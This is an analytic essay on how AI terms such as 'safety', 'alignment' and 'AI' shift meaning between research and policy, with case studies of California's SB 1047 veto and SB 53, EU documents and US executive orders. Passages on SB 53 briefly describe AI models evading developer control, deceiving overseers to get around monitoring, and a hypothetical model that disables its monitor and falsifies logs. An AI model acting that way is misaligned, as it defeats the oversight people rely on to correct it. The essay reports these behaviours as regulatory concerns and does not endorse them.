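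The word wasn't invented for this purpose, though. LaCroix and colleagues trace it to a 1982 work on text processing, where it meant a program's complete misreading, produced with no sign of error. Image-processing specialists used it in 1985 and 1999 for something useful that their programs did. Such language stayed mostly among experts until the 1990s, and LaCroix and colleagues have little objection to that use. They blame researchers for continuing to use it once everyone could predict how the public would understand it.

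For this reason, their definition of "strategic" doesn't require an intention to deceive. The misunderstanding only has to be foreseeable and rewarded by institutions. This makes the theory easy to apply but hard to test, because it counts both a researcher who innocently repeats a common term and a marketing department that chose the term to mislead people as glosslighting. To show that somebody exploits a double meaning, one would want to find the same speaker making the broad claim and then retreating from it. Their closest example is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The title says that this elicits "reasoning", while the text leaves open whether the network is reasoning.

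"Glosslighting" has the same problem. The word combines "glossary" with "gaslight", so most readers will take it as an accusation of deliberate manipulation, though its definition doesn't require intent. LaCroix and colleagues explain in a footnote that gaslighting need not be deliberate either, but they argue that footnotes don't excuse a misleading term.

*Strategic Polysemy* includes "alignment" in its list because the public hears a promise of moral harmony, while developers measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's ratings. That gap exists, but MIRI, a nonprofit with no AI product to sell, gave "aligned" its technical sense in 2014 to describe machines that nobody had built. This history doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that the end goal of such hype is "the accumulation of capital", though companies took up the word later and may well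 have liked how it sounded.

### Two maps of California

A vague word may also survive because it is useful to everyone involved. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes how people with little in common built a natural history museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, a sugar and shipping heir, paid for it. The zoologist Joseph Grinnell ran it and wanted to learn how the environment determines where species live. He depended on amateur naturalists, trappers and farmers for specimens, but most of them didn't need his theories. The university mainly wanted money and prestige.

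Many of them could agree to preserve California's nature, but they meant different things by it. The amateurs' maps of the state showed trails and campsites. The biologists' maps had the same outline but showed shaded "life zones". Star and Griesemer call California a "boundary object", meaning something flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all to recognise. Groups use such an object loosely when they are together and more precisely when they work separately.

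"Safety" seems to have worked this way at Bletchley, where 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration that none of them could have written alone. The idea also applies to regulation more generally. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) points out that the same AI system can be something engineers build, lawyers assess and managers run.

People can too easily call any vague word a boundary object after the event. Star herself complained about this in a 2010 article, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*. She wrote that other scholars had concentrated on flexible interpretation and neglected the rest of the concept, including how groups organise their work and move between the loose shared version of an object and their own precise ones.

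At the museum, that took a lot of effort. Grinnell got his collectors to record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook, using rules simple enough for someone who knew no biology. Star and Griesemer stress that these rules were about "how, and not what or why". A collector and a professor could disagree about evolution and still produce records that fitted together. The Bletchley Declaration had the loose shared word but no common way to test a model, which would have been its equivalent of the notebook. So the comparison explains how the countries reached agreement better than it explains how they could work together afterwards.

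### Words that someone has to enforce

Officials who write legal duties need wording that someone can check, which favours numbers, lists and documents over ideas. This would explain why President Biden's order defined red-teaming broadly but listed only four subjects for interim reports, and why "alignment" in the AI Act's annex is a step that a company can document.

The AI Act requires "adversarial testing" without defining it, and leaves codes, standards and courts to settle the details. This is a normal way to write laws, but it allows the term's meaning to change after the law has passed.

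Much official writing about AI creates no duties, so the need for enforcement can't have shaped it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) compares official descriptions of "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. None of these descriptions is legally binding. The EU's data protection supervisor describes agentic AI as involving several agents, while New Zealand's framework requires only one. A single program that books a trip by itself could therefore fit New Zealand's description but not the EU supervisor's.

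### How researchers and policy documents define AI

The best numerical evidence is about the term "AI" itself. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed 98 AI researchers in one study and 86 in another, both in 2019, and compared their answers with 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019. They sorted definitions with a scheme from a standard textbook, which separates definitions that compare a machine with people ("things that require intelligence when done by humans") from those that describe how well it reasons or achieves a goal, whether or not a person would do it that way.

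The researchers mostly preferred definitions that emphasise ideal reasoning or behaviour. In the first survey, 18 of them wrote a definition, and 13 of those definitions were of this kind. Because this sample was small, everyone in the second survey was asked to choose from four examples, and 65% chose one of this kind. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

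This counts against the simplest version of the first explanation. If policy documents simply reflected researchers' disagreements, the two groups should have had a similar mix of definitions. But about a third of the researchers in the second survey also chose a comparison with humans, so officials hadn't invented that meaning. They seem to have picked the meaning less popular among researchers, possibly because it is easier to explain to readers. Krafft and colleagues didn't ask anyone why they chose a definition, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone wanted to mislead the public.

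The study has other weaknesses. The documents came from companies and campaigners as well as governments. Microsoft and OpenAI were among the publishers, so some of the "policy" definitions may have come from organisations full of AI researchers. Krafft and colleagues also checked their sorting by searching for the word "human", which appeared in 28% of researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. This test is crude because it would count the definition they recommend, from the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), as a comparison with humans just for containing the phrase "human-defined objectives".

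Krafft and colleagues warn that comparing AI with people may lead governments to worry about future machines and overlook existing ones. The surveys give some reason for concern. In the first survey, about 80% of the researchers agreed that automatic licence plate readers are AI, and 83% thought discrimination was relevant to AI, compared with 42% for threats to humanity's existence. But Krafft and colleagues didn't check whether documents with humanlike definitions paid less attention to existing systems.

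*Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, examined 49 policy documents from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018, and found that many used "AI" similarly loosely, as an umbrella term. One EU advisory committee called the term a "catch-all".

### How companies write about safety

Companies' public statements are an obvious place to check whether speakers exploit double meanings. For *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou collected 75 documents by July 2025, 25 each from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About half were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. The researchers coded each document by subject and then by how it presented that subject, looking for patterns such as metaphors and for what the companies left out.

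They found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. The companies presented safety as a process that continues after release. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which is true but also helps excuse a company whose product goes wrong. The companies supported regulation in principle but wanted it kept narrow. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended changing liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing.

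De and colleagues conclude that this language strengthens the companies' authority and limits outside oversight. Companies that wanted to avoid blame might write this way, but so might people who sincerely thought that safety was a shared and unfinished task. Google also wrote that leaving the most far-reaching decisions about AI to companies "would be undemocratic", which suggests that keeping control was not its only aim.

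The study can't establish intent because it used no internal documents or interviews. De and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their reading of the texts is interpretive and doesn't generalise. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether government pages are any more definite about who takes the blame. Because De and colleagues think of safety as a broad concept, they searched for seven words, including "safety", "trust", "transparency" and "accountability". A page could enter the collection without using the word "safety", so the study is better evidence of how companies discuss responsibility than of what they mean by "safety".

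### Do glossaries help?

An official glossary does not always set a single meaning for each term. NIST published a glossary in March 2023, but its stated goal was "not to declare one specific meaning" for each term but to make people aware of the several meanings in use. In Defense One's *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development* (2023), Elham Tabassi of NIST nevertheless called it "difficult, but really important" for people to understand terms such as "bias" in the same way.

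Other official glossaries have similarly modest aims. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2023, doesn't aim at "complete harmonisation" and leaves out some terms that officials were still discussing. A lexicon from the U.S. Department of Defense has three separate definitions of "agent", depending on the kind of AI involved. These definitions help a reader who meets an unfamiliar word, but they record the ambiguity without resolving it.

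Officials do copy from these glossaries. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* takes most of its definitions from NIST. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, refers to both the transatlantic and the NIST definitions of "accountability". Copying shows that the wording spreads, but not that people then use the terms as defined when they write a speech or a budget request.

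No published study seems to show that an official definition, or any other remedy, has kept the use of an AI term steady. Two examples from earlier documents are discouraging. The US research plan of May 2023 defined "interpretability" much as NIST had four months before, then used it in another sense four pages later. The definition of AI in US law has nearly the same wording as the OECD one that Krafft and colleagues recommended. President Trump's order kept that definition but changed the name attached to it. These are only two anecdotes, and usage might have been even less consistent without the definitions.

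### The proposal of July 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes a standard taxonomy for AI security. For the paper, more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The taxonomy came ninth for cost-effectiveness and didn't make the top ten for importance, so the experts apparently thought it was cheap and worth doing, but not urgent.

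The proposal includes an online glossary that would change with usage, workshops between research communities, surveys of how people use the terms, a search for ambiguous wording in existing laws, and tests of whether the new definitions help people understand the terms better. The tests matter most, because without them nobody would know whether the other projects had worked. Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from other recommendations in the agenda, such as standards for red-teaming, but they don't mention the taxonomy in their conflict-of-interest disclosures.

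*AI Security Priorities* sensibly separates confusion from disagreement. A glossary can clear up the confusion when one person uses "control" to mean steering AI in general and another uses it to mean a particular set of safeguards. But if they disagree about whether a model should obey its user or serve society, defining "alignment" will only favor one side. In such cases, Gekker and colleagues want the glossary to describe the disagreement.

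The glossary's own definition of AI security, the problems and practices where AI and cybersecurity meet, shows how hard it is to stay neutral. It would exclude much of the British AI Security Institute's work, including its research on chemical and biological weapons. The institute has changed its name before, but it is unlikely to do so again to match this definition.

### Naming the harm, and plainer words

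Another remedy is to name the harm instead of using the umbrella term, as Anthony Aguirre recommended in the 2024 dispute over "safety". If a minister promises to test whether models help people make nerve agents, others can check that the promise was kept, which they cannot do with a promise of "safe AI". This is probably the most practical remedy because anyone can adopt it without waiting for a committee.

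Specific words can be ambiguous too, as Tabassi's example of "bias" shows. LaCroix and colleagues call "bias" misleading because it can make discrimination sound like a technical fault. A list of named harms also leaves out any harms its writers didn't think of, which an umbrella term might have covered.

LaCroix and colleagues would rather replace loaded words with literal ones. They revive the computer scientist Drew McDermott's complaint from the 1970s about programmers who named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested using a meaningless label like G0034, so that the programmer would have to convince people that G0034 really understood something.

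This is good discipline for a programmer, but no legislator could use G0034 in a bill. Ordinary words are more promising. "The model invented a source" is only slightly longer than "the model hallucinated" and suggests less about the model's mental life, although even "invented" makes it sound somewhat human. "Alignment" is harder to replace. LaCroix and colleagues note that programmers once called unintended behaviour a bug. But programmers can usually find a bug in the code and correct it, while a model that learned its behaviour from data may have no faulty line to correct. Calling the behaviour a bug could therefore mislead an official about how easy it is to fix.

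Habit is another obstacle. Luccioni has recommended elsewhere that scientific papers avoid the term "language model" because it is unclear, but *Strategic Polysemy* uses it throughout.

### What precision costs

A precise definition can prevent an agreement that a vague one would have allowed. Krafft and colleagues mention that failure to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon has been a major barrier in international talks on those weapons. The countries at Bletchley might not have reached an agreement if they had first had to settle whether safety includes fairness.

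Definitions also go out of date. According to Gekker and colleagues, early work on AI security dealt mostly with corrupted training data and inputs that fool a classifier. A law that fixed this meaning in 2016 would not have covered the theft of a model's weights or AI agents that attack the computers they run on. The OECD revised its definition of AI in 2023, four years after adopting it, partly to cover systems that generate content. Gekker and colleagues therefore warn against "premature standardization", which could also suppress useful differences of approach.

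Vagueness causes problems once people have to obey a rule. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that competing definitions make AI laws difficult to enforce, and reports that legal scholars criticised the definitions in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which stalled and never passed. A vague term is easier to defend in a joint declaration, which commits governments to little, than in a rule that can lead to a fine.

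Governments that disagree about what "safety" means could still follow the example of Grinnell's notebook and require testers to record the same facts, such as the version of the model, the questions they asked and how often it refused. Their results would then be comparable even if one government worried about weapons and another about discrimination. But the choice of facts wouldn't be neutral. Grinnell had his collectors record habitat because he needed it for his theories, and a form designed by people who worry about weapons might not have a space for an applicant's race.

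## Which changes of meaning affected policy outcomes?

A term can change its meaning in dozens of official documents without changing what any government does. Four questions help to show whether a change of meaning mattered:

1. Did the new meaning enter a binding text, a budget, an agency's remit or a required test?
2. Did a decision turn on it?
3. Would the research meaning probably have led to a different decision?
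4. Do other causes, such as a change of government, lobbying or competition with China, explain the outcome just as well?

A change of meaning probably affected the outcome if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. The third question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can repeat a decision with different wording. The next best evidence is what the same person decided about a similar proposal. For example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill on 29 September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later.

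### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if that training used a large amount of computing and cost more than $10 million.

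The bill used "safety" in the narrow sense, for preventing catastrophes. Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
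- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A model that rejected job applicants because of their race would not have caused a critical harm, however many people it rejected.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms. Before release, it had to carry out the tests, keep records that would let others repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to prevent such harms. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026.

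If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first penalty could reach $10 million.

Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The definition of an incident was close to the concerns of alignment research. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of a model's weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

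### How people described the bill

Supporters said the bill required little. In July 2024, Wiener called it a "light touch approach to AI safety" and pointed out that the large companies had already promised to test their models (Wiener 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to the Senate the year before, called it "a bare minimum" in an article that Wiener's office helped arrange (Bengio 2024, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*).

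The bill at first required developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was false, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement, and an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the objection in a letter to Wiener. It argued that company officers would have to swear to vague judgments, such as how large a harm their model might "reasonably" cause, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk imaginable.

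Opponents also said that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. In a letter against the bill, several Democratic members of Congress wrote that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do" (Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024)), which the bill didn't require either.

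The argument over the "kill switch" was less one-sided. In a *Fortune* opinion article, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote that the duty to be able to shut models down would "devastate the open-source community", because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone else might switch off. Wiener had replied to such claims a month earlier that an amendment made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. But the amendment was unclear, because it limited the duty to *copies* that the developer controlled and did not mention control where it referred to the covered model itself. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this, and the legislature later added the missing words.

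Even then, open-source developers had some reason to worry. A company that releases a model's weights can't stop others from removing the safeguards, so a court might decide that releasing a dangerous model was itself a failure to take reasonable care. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed for Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers.

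Li's claim that the bill would hurt "budding coders" was wrong, since few budding coders spend $10 million on a model. Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger objection, pointing out that some start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Wiener's repeated statement that start-ups weren't covered was therefore a little too strong.

The two sides also disagreed about liability. Wiener argued that people could already sue a developer whose carelessness harmed them, and Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, agreed that the bill mostly clarified an existing duty of reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts often limit such claims and that the attorney general's new powers went well beyond them. Both points are correct, because the duty already existed but the bill gave the state a new power to enforce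 it against AI developers. Wiener's letter also said that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill then also allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm, until the legislature removed that power at Anthropic's request. The final text ties the largest penalties to harm or imminent danger, but lists court orders separately without that condition.

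Some of the inaccurate descriptions spread from one opponent to another. *Lies and deception*, an article hostile to the bill's opponents, reports that Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members.

These descriptions probably affected the bill. The legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that has centuries of case law but may demand less. It also dropped the penalty for perjury. According to Brookings, misunderstandings helped bring about both changes. But "perjury" and "reasonable assurance" are legal terms whose meaning does not come from AI research.

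### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom (2024) then vetoed it, giving two main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

His first reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be "equally or even more dangerous". Many opponents had complained of nearly the opposite, that the bill would reach too many small developers. His argument is a good one under any meaning of safety. State officials could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum cost would have stayed, so a cheap model good at designing pathogens would have remained outside the law.

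His second reason was that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a "high-risk" environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

The meaning of "safety" affects how officials should judge a model's risk. If safety includes discrimination and privacy, where a model is used is a sensible guide, because the same model can do much more damage to people's lives when it screens tenants than when it writes a florist's newsletter. Where it is used is a much weaker guide if safety means preventing catastrophes. The model that writes the newsletter may also be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and people who want that explanation will not register as high-risk users. The risk then depends mainly on what the model can do, and the amount of computing used to train it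 is a rough indication of that.

Li had called it "most alarming" that the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes. Newsom didn't go that far, but he listed misinformation, privacy and jobs among the risks that other bills had dealt with. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought there was "no problem here to solve".

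### Did the veto turn on the meaning of "safety"?

On the first question, the narrow meaning appeared in a bill that never became law, and the wider meaning influenced the stated reasons for a binding decision. The answer to the second question seems to be yes if one reads only the veto message, in which Newsom said he was rejecting the bill partly because it ignored where AI would be used.

That is doubtful, because Newsom signed a second bill, SB 53, a year later. After the veto he had convened a working group on the most advanced models, and Fortune (2024) reported that Li, who had opposed the first bill, would lead the effort. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, deals only with catastrophes and ignores where people use a model.

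SB 53 differs from the earlier bill in the duties it imposes, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but the law doesn't require a way to shut models down or ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislature removed a requirement for independent audits while the bill was under discussion, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. On Newsom's worry about small models, SB 53 states that they may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

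The burden on companies probably mattered more to Newsom than the definition of risk. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and opponents had told him that the bill would drive companies away and help China catch up. Lobbying and economic interest explain the veto at least as well as any change in the meaning of "safety".

The comparison has weaknesses. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the working group may have persuaded him that a computing threshold was reasonable. Models also became more capable during the year. But even then, he would have changed his mind about the threshold because of new evidence, not because "safety" had changed meaning.

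Using the research meaning of "safety" probably would not have saved SB 1047 either. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined safety as the prevention of accidents, while the bill also covered deliberate misuse. A bill limited to accidents would have been open to the same complaints about cost and open-source software. A bill that also covered bias might have satisfied Li on one point, but it would have required even more of companies.

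### How SB 53 covers alignment without the word

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

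Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that this definition excludes bias, misinformation and privacy. The definition does cover a model that escapes control, which is close to what Jha and colleagues call takeover avoidance. The definitions in SB 53 don't use the word "alignment", although the law's opening says that policymakers can "align incentives".

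Some summaries make the clause on control sound broader than it is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evading control next to mass casualties, as if either were enough. Under the law, evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to deaths or damage on the required scale, so a developer that expected its model to ignore an instruction to stop a harmless task would not have to call this a catastrophic risk.

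The rules on incidents are closer to what alignment researchers worry about. Developers must report within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. For example, a company would probably have to report that a model working on the company's software had switched off the program that monitored it and falsified the log, if the model was also capable enough to do serious damage.

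The company would not have to report the same behaviour if it occurred in a test designed to provoke it. This exception is reasonable, because without it the companies that tested most thoroughly would have the most to report. But researchers have found much of their evidence of deception in such tests, so the state may not learn of a problem until it appears in real use.

The largest developers must also describe how they manage the risk of a model they use internally "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's emergency office, which keeps them confidential.

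This is relabelling, because the word changes but the concern stays the same. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* even restored the research term when it explained that the law was aimed at companies whose models could be catastrophic "if misused or misaligned". Leaving the word out probably made no difference. A company can usually find out whether a model evaded its controls, but has no reliable way to show that a model has the right goals. A model with the wrong goals might behave well for a long time before it did anything the law describes, but a law that used "alignment" would have had the same difficulty.

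### Which concepts survived into EU law?

Counting words misses any concern that enters a law without its usual name. This is a problem for the only broad study of the question. *Tracing the Moving Target*, by Deoda and Natani, is based on more than 500 EU documents published between January 2018 and April 2025 that contained at least one of 15 phrases, such as "trustworthy AI" and "safe AI". Deoda and Natani separated legal acts from preparatory papers to see which concepts moved between them.

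Until 2020 all the phrases appeared only in preparatory papers. "Trustworthy AI" was by far the most common, with 149 documents, but legal acts made up only about 15 to 20% of its appearances. "Ethical AI" appeared early and often, in 53 documents, but rarely in legal acts. Every document that used "fair AI" or "energy efficient AI" was a legal act, but there were only a handful of them, so this is weak evidence of the phrases' influence.

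"Safe AI" appeared in a small number of documents every year from 2019. "Explainable AI" was most common between 2020 and 2022 and then declined. The AI Act of 2024 nevertheless gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, so the term's decline does not mean that the EU lost interest in explanations. Deoda and Natani suggest that broader terms such as "trustworthy AI" absorbed some of the narrower ones.

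Deoda and Natani's category of binding documents is also too broad, since it includes proposals for directives and legislative resolutions, which may never become law. They didn't search for "alignment", "interpretability" or "red-teaming". The study is therefore better evidence that popular phrases often stay in preparatory papers than that any particular idea failed. Deoda and Natani think that concepts last when they fit a powerful political programme and officials can turn them into something measurable. SB 53 fits the second part of that explanation, because it uses measurable thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

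### The other cases

The British institute's change from "safety" to "security" is the strongest candidate for a change of meaning that affected policy. The institute's new remit reflected the new meaning, dropping bias and adding crime. The research meaning of "safety" would have led to a different remit, but not the one that critics of the change wanted. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) lists fairness and abuse as separate topics, so an institute that followed the paper would have studied neither racist chatbots nor fraud. There are also strong rival explanations for the new remit. The government wanted good relations with Washington, and the institute's staff had apparently never made bias a priority. The change of word may well have followed the decision to change the remit rather than caused it.

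President Biden's 2023 executive order also made red-teaming part of an official duty by requiring companies to report their results. Under the older security meaning, testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon wouldn't be red-teaming, because nobody is attacking the model. But the order listed the subjects it covered, so its drafters could have asked for "evaluations" and received much the same reports. The next administration ended the duty.

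In August 2024 NVCA (2024), the association of American venture capital firms, used the loose description of that duty as part of its case against California's SB 1047. It said federal rules already made companies disclose the outcomes of "all red-team safety assessments". The order's requirement was narrower, and President Trump revoked the order less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom's veto message mentioned federal work on safety guidance but not this duty, so there is no sign that the mistake influenced him.

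The law on explanations required reasons from the start, as American lending rules had for decades. The confusion over "interpretability" could have done more harm to research funding, because the 2023 US plan defined the term as a matter of communication. No public budget figures show that money went to the wrong research as a result.

In the AI Act's annex, "alignment" became a step that companies must document. If the annex had used the older meaning, companies might have had to provide evidence that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice now commit to providing some of that evidence, such as a statement of how the model should behave, so the difference is small for them. The EU's rules are still new, and a dispute over a company's documentation could change this conclusion.

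The order requires the officials it covers to write "Super Intelligence", but it kept the old legal definition of AI, so it didn't change any company's duties. Applying the research meaning would have made a very large difference, because hardly any system would qualify, but nobody in government seems to have done so.

| Case | Did the new meaning become binding? | Did it change the outcome? | Main rival cause | Confidence |
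|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" and the veto of SB 1047 | No, but it appears in the reasons for the veto | Probably not | The burden on companies, and their lobbying | Medium |
| Alignment under other names in SB 53 | Yes | No visible difference | The need for terms that a company can check | Medium |
| "Safety" to "security" at the British institute | Yes, in its remit | Perhaps slightly, on bias and crime | Relations with Washington; existing priorities | Medium |
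| Red-teaming in the 2023 order | Yes, until January 2025 | Probably not | The order's own list of subjects | Medium |
| Interpretability as explanation, in law | Yes | No | Older rights to reasons | High |
| Interpretability as communication, in US research funding | It entered a plan, but no known budget | Unknown | Agencies choose their own projects | Low |
| "Alignment" in the AI Act | Yes, in the rules on documentation | No visible difference so far | The Code of Practice fills part of the gap | Low to medium |
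| "Super Intelligence" | Yes, for federal agencies | It changed what officials write, but no company's duties | The old definition still applies | High for now |

The confidence levels are judgments, and the test is more likely to produce a "no" than a "yes". Lobbying and elections are usually easier to document than an official's misunderstanding, so answering the fourth question will often turn up a rival cause even where the wording mattered. The test also covers only one decision at a time, so it would miss a term's gradual effect on which experts an agency hired or which bills a legislator thought of writing.
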